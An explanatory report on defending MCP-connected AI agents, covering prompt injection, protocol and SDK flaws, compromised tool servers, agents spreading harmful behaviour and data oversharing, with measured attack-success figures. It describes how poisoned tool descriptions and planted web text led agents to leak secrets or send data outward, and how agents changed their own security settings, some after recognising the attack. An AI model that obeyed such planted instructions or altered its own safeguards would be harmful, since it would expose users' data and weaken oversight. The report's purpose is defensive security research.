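# Defending tool-using AI agents against misaligned tool calls, shared-protocol flaws, compromised dependencies, spreading behaviour and data leaks

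## How agents use tools, and five failures to defend against

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result, repeating until the task is done. The model itself only produces text, but the software treats some of that text as requests to use tools, which lets the agent send email, edit files, move money or run code. Most agents now connect to their tools through one open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024.

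Defending an agent means making sure its actions match what the user asked for, and limiting the damage when they don't. Much of this is ordinary software security, but agents are unusual because any text they read while working, whether from web pages, documents or other programs, can change what they do next.

### One task, step by step

*SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, uses the example of an agent that books corporate travel. An employee asks it for a flight to a conference in Berlin and a hotel nearby.

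The employee's request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that builds its context, holds its settings and executes its tool calls. The context is everything the model reads before it responds: the request, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model then uses this context to produce a tool call, a request to run a named function with given parameters. In this example, the call might be a web search for hotels near the conference.

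At this point the tool call is still only text, and the harness can run it or refuse. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) places a guardrail here, a check outside the agent's model that can allow, block or return a proposed tool call. If the call passes, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then generates the next step, which may be another tool call, a question to the employee or a final answer.

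In Yang and colleagues' version, the search turns up a blog post claiming that one hotel gives a corporate discount through an outside service. The agent downloads and runs a code library that the post suggests. Developers ordinarily list a program's libraries before deploying it, so a security team can check the exact versions in advance. The team can't do that here, because the agent picked the library in the middle of a task.

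### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the current specification, describes how MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, and for an agent it contains the harness. The host decides which connections to allow, handles the user's consent and gathers the results into the model's context. A client is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. A server, or tool server, is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. The travel agent might have one client for an airline's server, another for a hotel chain's and a third for the company calendar.

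This design keeps the servers separate. Each one should receive only the information it needs, and the full conversation stays with the host. The hotel server cannot read the calendar, but its text enters the same model context as the calendar entries, and the model can call the calendar server in response to that text. Only the host can control this. According to the Model Context Protocol project's overview, the protocol covers only the exchange of context, and each application decides how to use the model and manage the context it receives.

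Before an agent can use a tool, the client requests a list of the server's tools. The response gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the parameters the tool accepts (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The client forwards the descriptions into the model's context, as Kraishan (2026) notes in *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. The model needs the descriptions to identify what each tool is for, so whoever writes a tool's description also writes part of what the model reads.

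Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much a tool's description affects whether a model uses it. They offered models two tools that worked identically, rewrote the description of one, and counted how often the model correctly used each. With the most effective rewrites, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. The order of the tools also mattered. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. Both models are old by now, and a current one may be harder to sway, but it would still have little besides the name, description and schema on which to base its choice.

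The Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call, so an application can leave the human out and still conform. An earlier revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), described tools as "arbitrary code execution", meaning that a tool may be able to run any program its author chooses on the machine where it operates.

### Other text that reaches the model

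Besides tool descriptions and search results, an agent may also read skills and instruction files. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that adds to what an agent can do. One for the travel agent might contain the company's booking rules and a script for filling in expense forms. An instruction file is a document, often kept in a project's folder, that the harness loads at the start of a session. Both give the agent standing instructions and may come from someone other than the user.

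Long-term memory consists of notes that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in a later one. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security, that a false entry can go unused for weeks and then return as trusted context, long after the web page it came from has gone. The attacker may not need direct access to the stored notes. Yang and colleagues cite an attack that planted records through ordinary queries alone and succeeded in 76.8% of attempts on average.

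Agents also read messages from other agents. The travel agent might send its receipts to a second agent that files expenses. Such a message usually mixes requests ("file this under marketing") with claims of fact ("the manager approved it"). Xu and colleagues warn that the receiving agent may accept both without checking either.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. In *Agentic AI Security*, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types to the agent, from indirect injection, where the attacker puts the text somewhere the agent will later look. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for an agent with tools, because the attacker needs no access to the system. In the travel example, the blog post could contain a hidden instruction to send the employee's itinerary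 to an outside address.

In December 2025, David C explained how prompt injection differs from SQL injection, an older attack that security staff often compare it with, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact instead.

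Developers label which parts of the stream came from the user and which came from a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models to find out why. They wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained classifiers to identify, from the model's internal activity, which role it had assigned to the text. Then they removed the labels from an ordinary conversation about gardening. The classifiers recognised the model's own reasoning almost as well without the labels (83%) as with them (85%), which means that the style of the text carried the same signal as the label. When style and label conflict, the model tends to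 judge the role by style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

There is also a proof that the problem cannot go away completely inside models of this kind. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that turn trusted instructions and untrusted content into the same sort of internal representation. They ask how well any test could tell the two apart from the representation alone. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

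$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of representations have the same distribution to 1 when they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best test gets the source wrong 5% of the time. For single words the overlap is certain, since "write" has the same starting representation whoever wrote it. For the representations deeper in the model, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap, and the measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that the assumption is reasonable.

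Pant and colleagues also argue that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that determines whether the model calls a tool, and that no finite amount of training can cover every way of encoding the same content. They conclude that no defence inside such a model can be guaranteed to stop every attack. Training may still make successful attacks rare, and the theorem does not cover systems in which a separate mechanism outside the model authorises each tool call.

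### The five failures

*Tool-call misalignment* occurs when an agent proposes a tool call that departs from what the user asked for, whether or not an attacker caused it. For example, the employee asks the agent to hold a seat, and the agent buys it. The agent may have chosen the wrong tool, set a parameter incorrectly or misread an unclear request.

A *flaw in the shared protocol* is a weakness in MCP itself or in the common software that implements it. Everyone who builds on the flawed component inherits the flaw, including the travel agent's developers, even if they made no mistake of their own. This reliance of many systems on one component is called a monoculture.

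A *compromised dependency* is a tool server, skill or software package that an attacker has built or altered to do harm. The discount library in the travel example could be one. Kraishan points out that a server installed from the registry gets the same access as the person who runs it, including to their logins, files and network, so the damage can reach well beyond hotel bookings.

*Spreading behaviour* is harmful behaviour that passes from one agent to another through messages, shared files or memory. The travel agent might copy a planted instruction into its message to the expenses agent, which follows it and passes it on. Yang and colleagues stress that this can happen without a bug in anyone's code. A bad habit, such as cheating on a task, could spread the same way.

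*Private data passed too widely* means that a component receives more personal or confidential information than its task requires, which can happen even when every party is honest. For example, the hotel needs only a name and two dates, but the agent sends the employee's passport number and whole calendar.

Of these five, only the compromised dependency needs an attacker by definition. A protocol flaw exists without one, though it usually causes harm only when someone exploits it. Misaligned calls, spreading habits and oversharing can all happen while everyone acts in good faith. Chhabra and colleagues list badly worded requests and drift over long conversations among the causes of harm without an adversary. This affects the choice of defence, because a filter that searches for malicious text won't catch the problem when an employee writes "sort out my Berlin trip" and the agent books a non-refundable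 ticket.

### What a defence has to show

A usable defence requirement specifies the failure, a measure that interrupts it, where the system enforces that measure, and evidence of its effect and side effects. A vague requirement such as "handle web content carefully" is hard to enforce and harder to test. For the passport number, the measure could be a rule that removes it from any call to a hotel server. The harness would enforce the rule before the client sends anything. The evidence would be the number of leaks in tests with and without the rule, and the number of bookings that fail because of it.

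A rule in the model's context appears alongside the attacker's text, and the model may follow either. David C therefore recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model and that limit what the system can do.

Four measures describe most of the effect and cost. Suppose a company tests a guardrail on its travel agent, with 100 attack trials and 200 ordinary tasks. In 50 of the ordinary tasks the agent proposes a misaligned call, and in the other 150 it does not. The figures are invented:

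| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, guardrail off | 40 of 100 attack trials | 40% |
| Attack success rate, guardrail on | 8 of 100 attack trials | 8% |
| Missed detections | 5 of 50 tasks with a misaligned call | 10% |
| Unnecessary interventions | 18 of 150 tasks without one | 12% |
| Task success, guardrail off | 140 of 200 ordinary tasks | 70% |
| Task success, guardrail on | 126 of 200 ordinary tasks | 63% |

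The attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the attacker achieves their goal. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a test suite for tool servers, measures a fix's effect by the drop in this rate. By that measure, the effect here would be 32 percentage points. Its rates cover only the runs that its automatic checker completed, so readers comparing results need to know what each study left out.

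Missed detections are misaligned cases that the guardrail lets through, and unnecessary interventions are sound cases that it stops. The two figures need to be read together, because a guardrail that blocks every call misses nothing but makes the agent useless. Task success reflects part of the harm from unnecessary interventions. In the example, 14 of the 18 tasks that the guardrail wrongly stopped would otherwise have succeeded. If the guardrail had asked the employee to confirm, some of them might have gone through, but confirming would have taken the employee's time.

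She and her colleagues also count interventions on successful tasks separately from unnecessary ones, because an agent can reach a benchmark's expected result by guessing correctly at an unclear request. Their simple comparison guardrail, a single prompt asking a model to judge the call, intervened on 31.2% of successful runs in one benchmark.

The guardrail's usefulness also depends on how often misaligned calls occur in real use. In the invented test, they appear in a quarter of ordinary tasks. If the true share were 1 in 100, the same guardrail would catch 9 of the 10 misaligned tasks in every 1,000 and wrongly stop about 119 of the other 990. Staff would see roughly 13 false alarms for every real catch, and people who see that many tend to start approving everything.

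## Depending on a single tool protocol

An organisation that connects its agents through MCP depends on a shared specification, the tool servers that other people publish, and usually an official software development kit (SDK). An SDK is code for one programming language that handles the protocol's messages, so developers can build a client or server without working from the specification.

When the project released its latest revision on 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its four best-supported kits (TypeScript, Python, Go and C#). The Python and TypeScript kits had each passed a billion total downloads. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gave a monthly figure above 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads overstate the number of systems using the kits, because automated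 builds fetch the same package repeatedly.

Counts of MCP servers on the public internet vary with the method. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a scan by the company Censys that found 12,520 in late April 2026. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 28,715 candidates from search engines and could confirm only 7,973 as live.

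Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware. The donation changed who governs the standard, but everyone who uses it still depends on the same specification and development kits. Until the July 2026 revision, the project had no formal policy for removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning, as the foundation acknowledges. Developers now get at least twelve months' notice and a public list of deprecated features.

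### The dispute over local connections

In April 2026 the security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a disclosure about how the official kits start tool servers on the user's machine. In a local connection, the client launches the server as a program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). The kit takes the launch command from the application's configuration. OX Security found that the kits run whatever command they receive. If the command does not start a tool server, the kit returns an error only after the command has run.

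This does no harm while the developer writes the command. If an application lets a user, a web request or the agent itself change that setting, whoever controls it can run any program with the application's access. OX ran commands on six live platforms this way, made more than 30 disclosures, and listed ten affected products:

| Product | Route to the launch setting | Status when OX published |
|---|---|---|
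| LiteLLM | Configuration from a logged-in user | Patched |
| Bisheng | User interface, with registration open to anyone | Patched |
| DocsGPT | Intercepted request that changed the connection type | Patched |
| Upsonic | Bypass of a list of allowed commands | Warning |
| Windsurf | Prompt injection, with no action by the user | Reported |
| GPT Researcher | User interface | Reported |
| Agent Zero, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Fay Framework | User or web interface, without a login | Reported |

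The agent in Windsurf, a coding tool, can edit the file that lists its connections. Text from a hostile website could therefore make the agent add a local server, and the server's launch command ran immediately.

OX estimated the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download figure probably counts some installations twice. A commentator's blog post, flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, lists 73 million downloads for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the Python kit, so installing either can also download the kit. More importantly, download counts can't show how many applications are open to this attack, because an application is open to it only if outsiders can influence the launch setting.

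OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic replied that running the command is an explicit part of how local servers work and added, as quoted by flyingpenguin, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". According to OX Security, Anthropic declined to change the protocol and considers sanitising input the developer's job. LangChain, whose adapter passes the same setting through to the official kit, also put the responsibility on the application's author.

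Anthropic has a reasonable case. A local connection exists to launch a program, and since every tool server is a different program, the kit has no natural list of safe commands. Most programming languages have a function that runs a command, and their makers likewise expect developers to keep untrusted input away from it.

But ten products made the same mistake, which suggests that many developers don't see the danger. OX proposed two changes that would keep the feature. Developers could register permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from those, or the kit could run arbitrary commands only after developers switched on an option labelled as unsafe. The option would warn developers at the moment they create the risk, though it would not block an attack by itself. Legitimate users would need to add only one line of code.

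Flowise, a tool for building agents, complicates both positions. Its developers knew about the risk, so they permitted only certain programs and stripped special characters from the input. OX got past these filters in one step by misusing a permitted program. OX reasonably concludes that filters written by individual developers are not enough, but a similar list of permitted programs in the official kit could fail in the same way unless it fixed each command's parameters as well as its name.

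The Model Context Protocol announcement of July 2026 lists no change to how local connections launch programs, so securing those launches is still up to deployers. Fixes in the affected products have been uneven. OX had reached Langflow, an IBM-owned framework, through a session token that anyone could obtain without logging in. It reported the problem on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers acknowledged it directly on 18 March. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes an IBM bulletin from late October about two critical Langflow flaws that attackers can exploit without an account. One was an automatic login that gave any visitor full administrator access. Earlier fixes had made the login tokens expire sooner but had not stopped visitors from obtaining them.

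### Configuration as a weak point

A launch command is one of many settings that determine what an agent can do. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on settings with attacks elsewhere in the harness. Their 128 test cases cover six phases of the harness's work: configuration, adding extensions, routine operation, storing state, high-impact actions and recovery from an incident. Each case gives the agent an ordinary task over three user messages and places an adversarial instruction in material the agent will come across, such as a setup guide or an email.

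The researchers tested six models on up to three harnesses (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes), which made 14 combinations, and ran every case three times in a fresh sandbox. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the results. It agreed with fixed automatic checks on attack success in 89.7% of 360 sampled runs. Attack success rates ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
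| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.7% | – | – |

GLM-5.2 was over four times as vulnerable on OpenClaw as on Nanobot, so a safety result for a model alone is of little use to someone deploying it in a particular harness. Noticing the attack did not reliably prevent it. On OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 identified a risk in 97.9% of runs and the attack succeeded in 31.2%, so both happened in at least 29% of runs.

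Configuration had the highest average attack success on all three harnesses. In many of the successful attacks, the agent changed a security setting while doing a task the user had authorised. Someone who asks an agent to set up a connection expects it to change settings, and one wrong value among several is hard to notice.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has inferred from this pattern that the harnesses share an inherited design. The benchmark can't establish that, because the same four models ran on all three harnesses and the weakness may lie in the models. The harnesses also faced the same cases, so if the configuration attacks were simply harder to resist, that phase would come out worst everywhere. Testing the inference would require varying MCP or shared code, which Bai and colleagues did not do. The large differences between harnesses also suggest that their individual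 designs matter a good deal.

### Inherited flaws and repeated mistakes

Teams can make the same mistake independently. Stanciuc (October 2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed a server-side request forgery flaw in their tool servers. A server with this flaw fetches an address that someone else supplies without checking where it leads, which can give an attacker access to internal systems.

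Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who reported all five flaws, had predicted in May that teams with no common code or owner would make this mistake. JPMorgan's case is especially good evidence of this. According to Mohiuddin, the bank copied its component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the bank's own changes introduced the flaw. The five cases show that the mistake recurs without shared code, though they are too few to show how common it is.

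Software built on a protocol's official kits can also inherit their flaws. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the specification with the official Python and TypeScript kits to find rules that the kits fail to enforce. Their tool matched the formal rules on message structure automatically, and a language model looked for missing behavioural checks. They then examined the code and ran tests to remove false positives, which left 32 of the 83 candidates, 13 in Python and 19 in TypeScript.

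To test whether the gaps reach real deployments, they sent malformed web addresses in two descriptive fields to 32 public servers written in TypeScript. All 32 accepted both, which shows a gap in the kit reappearing in every server tested. A bad address in such a field is harmless until later code opens or displays it.

Five of the gaps found in both kits concerned the structure of messages, and Sun and colleagues think the rules behind them may be hard to turn into working checks in any language. Another six structural gaps appeared only in the Python kit and eleven only in the TypeScript kit.

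The deployer's remedy depends on the cause. Upgrading the kit can fix an inherited gap, and moving to another kit may avoid it. If the task makes the mistake likely, changing kits won't help, and every team has to check its own server.

### Whether a shared protocol is worth the risk

With a shared protocol, a security team has to learn only one authorization model, researchers examine the same code, and maintainers can fix it in one place. A flaw in the official Python kit, disclosed in September 2026, shows how far these benefits hold in practice.

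When an MCP client needs to log in, it asks the tool server which login service to use. A malicious server could name an attacker's service, and the official MCP Python SDK would send the application's credentials there. The maintainers fixed this in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. But according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), the upgrade doesn't protect two of the SDK's login components until the deployer also specifies which login service they should trust. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides warnings of that type by default.

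Developers using the common kit therefore didn't have to write the fix themselves, but each still had to install it and perhaps change a setting. The same would apply to OX's proposals, so its claim that a root patch would "instantly" have protected millions of users is exaggerated.

The argument from scrutiny has decent support. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, checked ten official kits against the specification's 275 clauses, of which only 59 (21.5%) apply unconditionally. Developers of different kits made different choices about the rest. For example, the TypeScript kit notified clients when a server changed its tools, but the Python kit did not, which made it easier for a server to add a poisoned tool description unnoticed.

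Their analysis found 1,270 omissions and marked all but five as exploitable, so the 1,265 potential risks they reported are better read as a count of missing features than of vulnerabilities. Still, maintainers acknowledged 20 of the 26 they submitted, and then invited the researchers to add their tool to the project's conformance testing. The shared protocol gave them a central place to send the tool, which they would not have had if they were studying ten unrelated protocols.

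Conformance testing also has limits. The project's blog reports that the official Ruby kit passes 100% of the conformance tests. In Sun and colleagues' study, the Python and TypeScript kits also passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite, yet the suite detected none of the 32 gaps. The suite mostly sends valid messages to a running server, while many of the gaps appear only when a message breaks the rules.

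The main argument against a shared protocol is that failures happen together. Suppose that each of $N$ systems fails in a given year with probability $p$, and that any two failures have correlation $\rho$. The share of systems that fail has an average of $p$ whatever the correlation. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var} = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1-\rho}{N} + \rho\right)$$

As $N$ grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero but the second does not, so adding systems no longer spreads the risk. With 100 systems that each have a 1% yearly chance of failure, the standard deviation of the share that fails is about 1 percentage point if failures are independent and about 7 points if their correlation is 0.5. An average of one system fails per year in both cases, but with correlated failures, many years have few or no failures and a few years have very many.

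*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to the capital a firm would need against its agents' losses. It calculates that a single agent requires $2,245. The requirement falls to $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 if they all run on the same base model. These figures are theoretical and concern shared models, so they illustrate the effect but do not estimate it for MCP. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that backup agents that share a model with the primary agents can fail on the same inputs, though it also notes that standardisation makes systems easier to maintain and predict.

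Whether to standardise therefore depends on how much it lowers $p$ compared with how much it raises $\rho$, and nobody has measured either effect for MCP. A single company has little choice, since most of the tools it wants come with MCP, but it can control how many of its own systems one flaw would reach.

### What the revisions fixed

The first version of MCP had no authorization rules, and each later revision has added some. Most of them concern OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account on another service without learning the password. The application receives a token, a digital pass with certain permissions, from a login service. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, and Zhou and colleagues trace the changes:

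| Revision | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No framework; developers decide |
| March 2025 | Adds a framework based on OAuth 2.1 for remote connections |
| June 2025 | Ties tokens to the server they are meant for, so that another server cannot obtain and use them |
| November 2025 | Recommends that clients identify themselves through a published document |
| July 2026 | Requires clients to check which login service answered; ties credentials to the service that issued them; deprecates automatic client registration |

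The July 2026 revision also removed sessions. Previously, a client and server opened a session with a handshake and referred back to it in later messages. Now each request includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, and web headers name the method and the tool. A gateway, a checkpoint through which an organisation routes its agents' traffic, can use these headers to decide which calls to allow.

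Removing sessions leaves more for deployers to check. A server that needs to remember something between calls can issue a handle, a short string that the model passes back later. The travel agent's airline server might use one to refer to an unfinished booking. Kale warns that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation may be able to use a handle, so the server has to confirm on every request that the handle belongs to the caller. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports a concern from the network company Akamai that if a request's headers name one tool and its body another, a gateway that reads only the headers may approve the wrong call.

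A server can also still operate without authorization. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) notes that the specification treats OAuth as optional, and found that 91.8% of the 414 internet-facing servers he audited in July 2026 did not use it. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of their much larger sample had no authentication. Most of those they examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. They also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. They chose only servers that support automatic client registration, which the July revision deprecates, so the result may not hold for OAuth servers in general.

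### Why old servers stay in use

A new revision has no effect on a server until its operator updates the server. Updating to the July 2026 revision is harder than usual because it breaks compatibility for software that relies on sessions. Operators also have little immediate pressure to update, since the deprecated features will keep working for at least a year.

Some servers are no longer maintained. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports on Glow Labs' research into sessions where a coding agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from its model's training data. The researchers looked only at such sessions, so this doesn't show how often agents choose deprecated servers. The packages they counted had been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since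 July 2025, and the researchers found four high-severity flaws in them. The maintainers archived the code in May 2025 and will not fix it.

Security teams may not know such servers are there. The agent runs them through a package tool that leaves no entry in the project's dependency file, the flaws have no public identifiers for a scanner to look up, and the software inventory does not list the servers.

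Servers on the internet also come and go quickly. Padilla found that 41.6% of those he confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later. A company's annual list would miss most of these changes.

### What a deployer needs

The team first needs an inventory of every tool server in use, with its protocol version, the kit version it was built on and the person responsible for it. Glow Labs' findings mean the team has to read the configuration on the machines where agents run, as well as dependency files. For remote servers on the new revision, a gateway can record the protocol version from each request. There is direct evidence that ordinary inventories miss tool servers, but the claim that a better inventory reduces harm is inferred from research on older software, such as a study by Lauinger and colleagues, cited by Padilla, of websites running outdated JavaScript libraries.

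With the inventory, the team can estimate the blast radius of each shared component, meaning everything that a flaw in it could reach. Suppose a company has 30 applications built on the Python kit that had the September flaw. If 12 of them log in to remote servers through an affected component, and 4 of those connect to servers outside the company's control, only those 4 are exposed. The damage depends on what their credentials give access to. The support for this step is again an analogy. Padilla cites work by Zimmermann and colleagues on the npm package registry, where one vulnerable package could expose hundreds of thousands of dependent projects. No comparable study has followed a flaw through MCP deployments to the losses it caused.

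Servers should also be isolated from one another, so that a compromised one can't use another's access. MCP already gives each server its own client, but the model reads all their outputs in the same context. Each server should therefore have its own credentials and process, following least privilege, and untrusted servers should be kept away from agents that handle sensitive accounts. Dhamsania cites a test by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 in which attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time against an agent with five connected servers. That is a good reason to worry about combining servers, but a single rate can't show how much separating them would help.

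The team needs a way to switch off or replace each connection without stopping the whole agent. After the September flaw, removing the server was not enough, because a client that might have connected to an untrusted server also needed a new secret and had to have its existing tokens revoked at the login service. For an archived server with a known flaw, replacement may be the only lasting fix. Sun and colleagues' results give some support to keeping an alternative built on a different kit, since the Python kit shared only five of the 16 structural gaps in the TypeScript kit, but maintaining two kits takes more work. Nobody has measured how much faster a prepared team recovers.

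Some defences have to work before an upstream fix arrives. These include fixing launch commands in advance, preventing agents from editing their own connection settings, checking addresses before a server fetches them, and pinning approved versions. Sun and colleagues measured, on a small scale, what local checks can add. Besides the two descriptive fields, they sent a malformed identifier in an active request for data. Of the 21 servers that offered this function, 15 rejected the identifier, 5 looked it up and found nothing, and 1 accepted it. All 21 had accepted the malformed descriptive fields, which suggests that many deployments add their own checks to requests that make the server act. Flowise's filter was also a local check, so a team should attack its own defences before relying on them.

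## Vetting and pinning tools, skills and packages

A program's supply chain consists of its components and the people who write and distribute them. For ordinary software, including an agent's harness and tool servers, developers can choose the components in advance. But an agent can also add components while it works, as the travel agent did with the discount library. It can also look up a tool in a registry or load a skill. Yang and colleagues therefore describe ordinary supply chains as static and an agent's as dynamic.

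Plain text can also be a dependency, because the wording of a tool description, skill or instruction file changes what an agent does. Even documentation can determine what an agent installs. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, researchers found references to unclaimed names in llms.txt files on 120 domains. These files guide AI models through a website's documentation. An attacker who claimed one of those names could supply the code that agents install when they follow the documentation.

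Settings files are another kind of text that can act as code. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that added a launcher for its malware to seven kinds of settings file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. A developer could start the malware just by opening a copied project.

### From finding a tool to using it

Yang and colleagues divide an agent's use of a tool into three stages. Suppose the travel agent needs to convert a hotel price from euros to dollars. It first finds a tool by matching this need to a name in a list or registry. The harness then loads the tool's code and starts it. Finally, the agent invokes the tool with parameters, and the tool runs with whatever credentials and files it can reach.

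Four conditions have to hold for this to be safe, and breaking any one of them is enough to cause harm:

- *Right identity.* The tool is the one that its name and publisher suggest.
- *Truthful description.* The tool does what its description leads the agent to expect.
- *Bounded authority.* The tool can reach only what the task requires.
- *Unaltered code.* The code that runs is the code that someone approved.

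An attack on the finding stage gets the agent to choose the wrong tool. Models sometimes generate plausible names for packages that do not exist, and the same names recur across models, so an attacker can register one in advance. An attacker can also write a tool description that closely matches common requests, which may push the genuine tool down the search results.

At the loading stage, the agent has chosen the right tool, but the code is harmful. The code may contain a hidden function that activates only under certain conditions, or bring in another package that runs its own code during installation, before the agent has called anything. At the invocation stage, even a genuine tool with genuine code can cause harm if it has too much access or an attacker has influenced its parameters.

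### Poisoned tool descriptions

A poisoned tool description has instructions for the model hidden in its explanation of what the tool does. It can affect the agent even if the agent never calls the tool, because the harness puts every available tool's description into the model's context.

The best-known early measurement was MCPTox, a benchmark from August 2025. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that MCPTox had 1,348 malicious cases built around 45 real tool servers and 353 real tools, and that more capable models were often easier to exploit. The attack success rate reached 72.8% for the most vulnerable model. MCPTox measured whether a model produced the attacker's tool call, but did not run the call.

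In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran tool calls with 18 models, connecting each to two tool servers through eleven agent frameworks (libraries that supply much of an agent's harness) and one plain programming interface. One server offered legitimate functions for files and web requests, while the other served poisoned tool descriptions. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's working folder, gave the agent an ordinary request, and recorded whatever reached a server that stood in for the attacker's. In July 2026, they tested 45 attack scenarios on every combination of model and framework or interface, for a total of 9,720 tests.

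The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict, but the researchers defined success broadly. Of the 2,113 successes, only 255 (about 2.8% of runs with a verdict) ended with the secret reaching the attacker's server. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made the call but nothing reached the server, mostly because the malicious tools in the test only recorded the calls they received. The 22.9% therefore measures how often agents obey a poisoned description, and the 2.8% probably understates how often a real attacker would get the data.

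The choice of model made the largest difference:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The pattern in MCPTox no longer holds everywhere. Anthropic's newest models did much better than its previous generation, though Mistral Large 3 was still twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. The low rates may understate the risk from new attacks, because all the scenarios came from published techniques and a model may have seen similar attacks in training. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

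None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence, and nine of the twelve set-ups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI did better (16.6%) because it doesn't allow two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. AG2's 4.6% came from a quirk in how it executes calls, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice.

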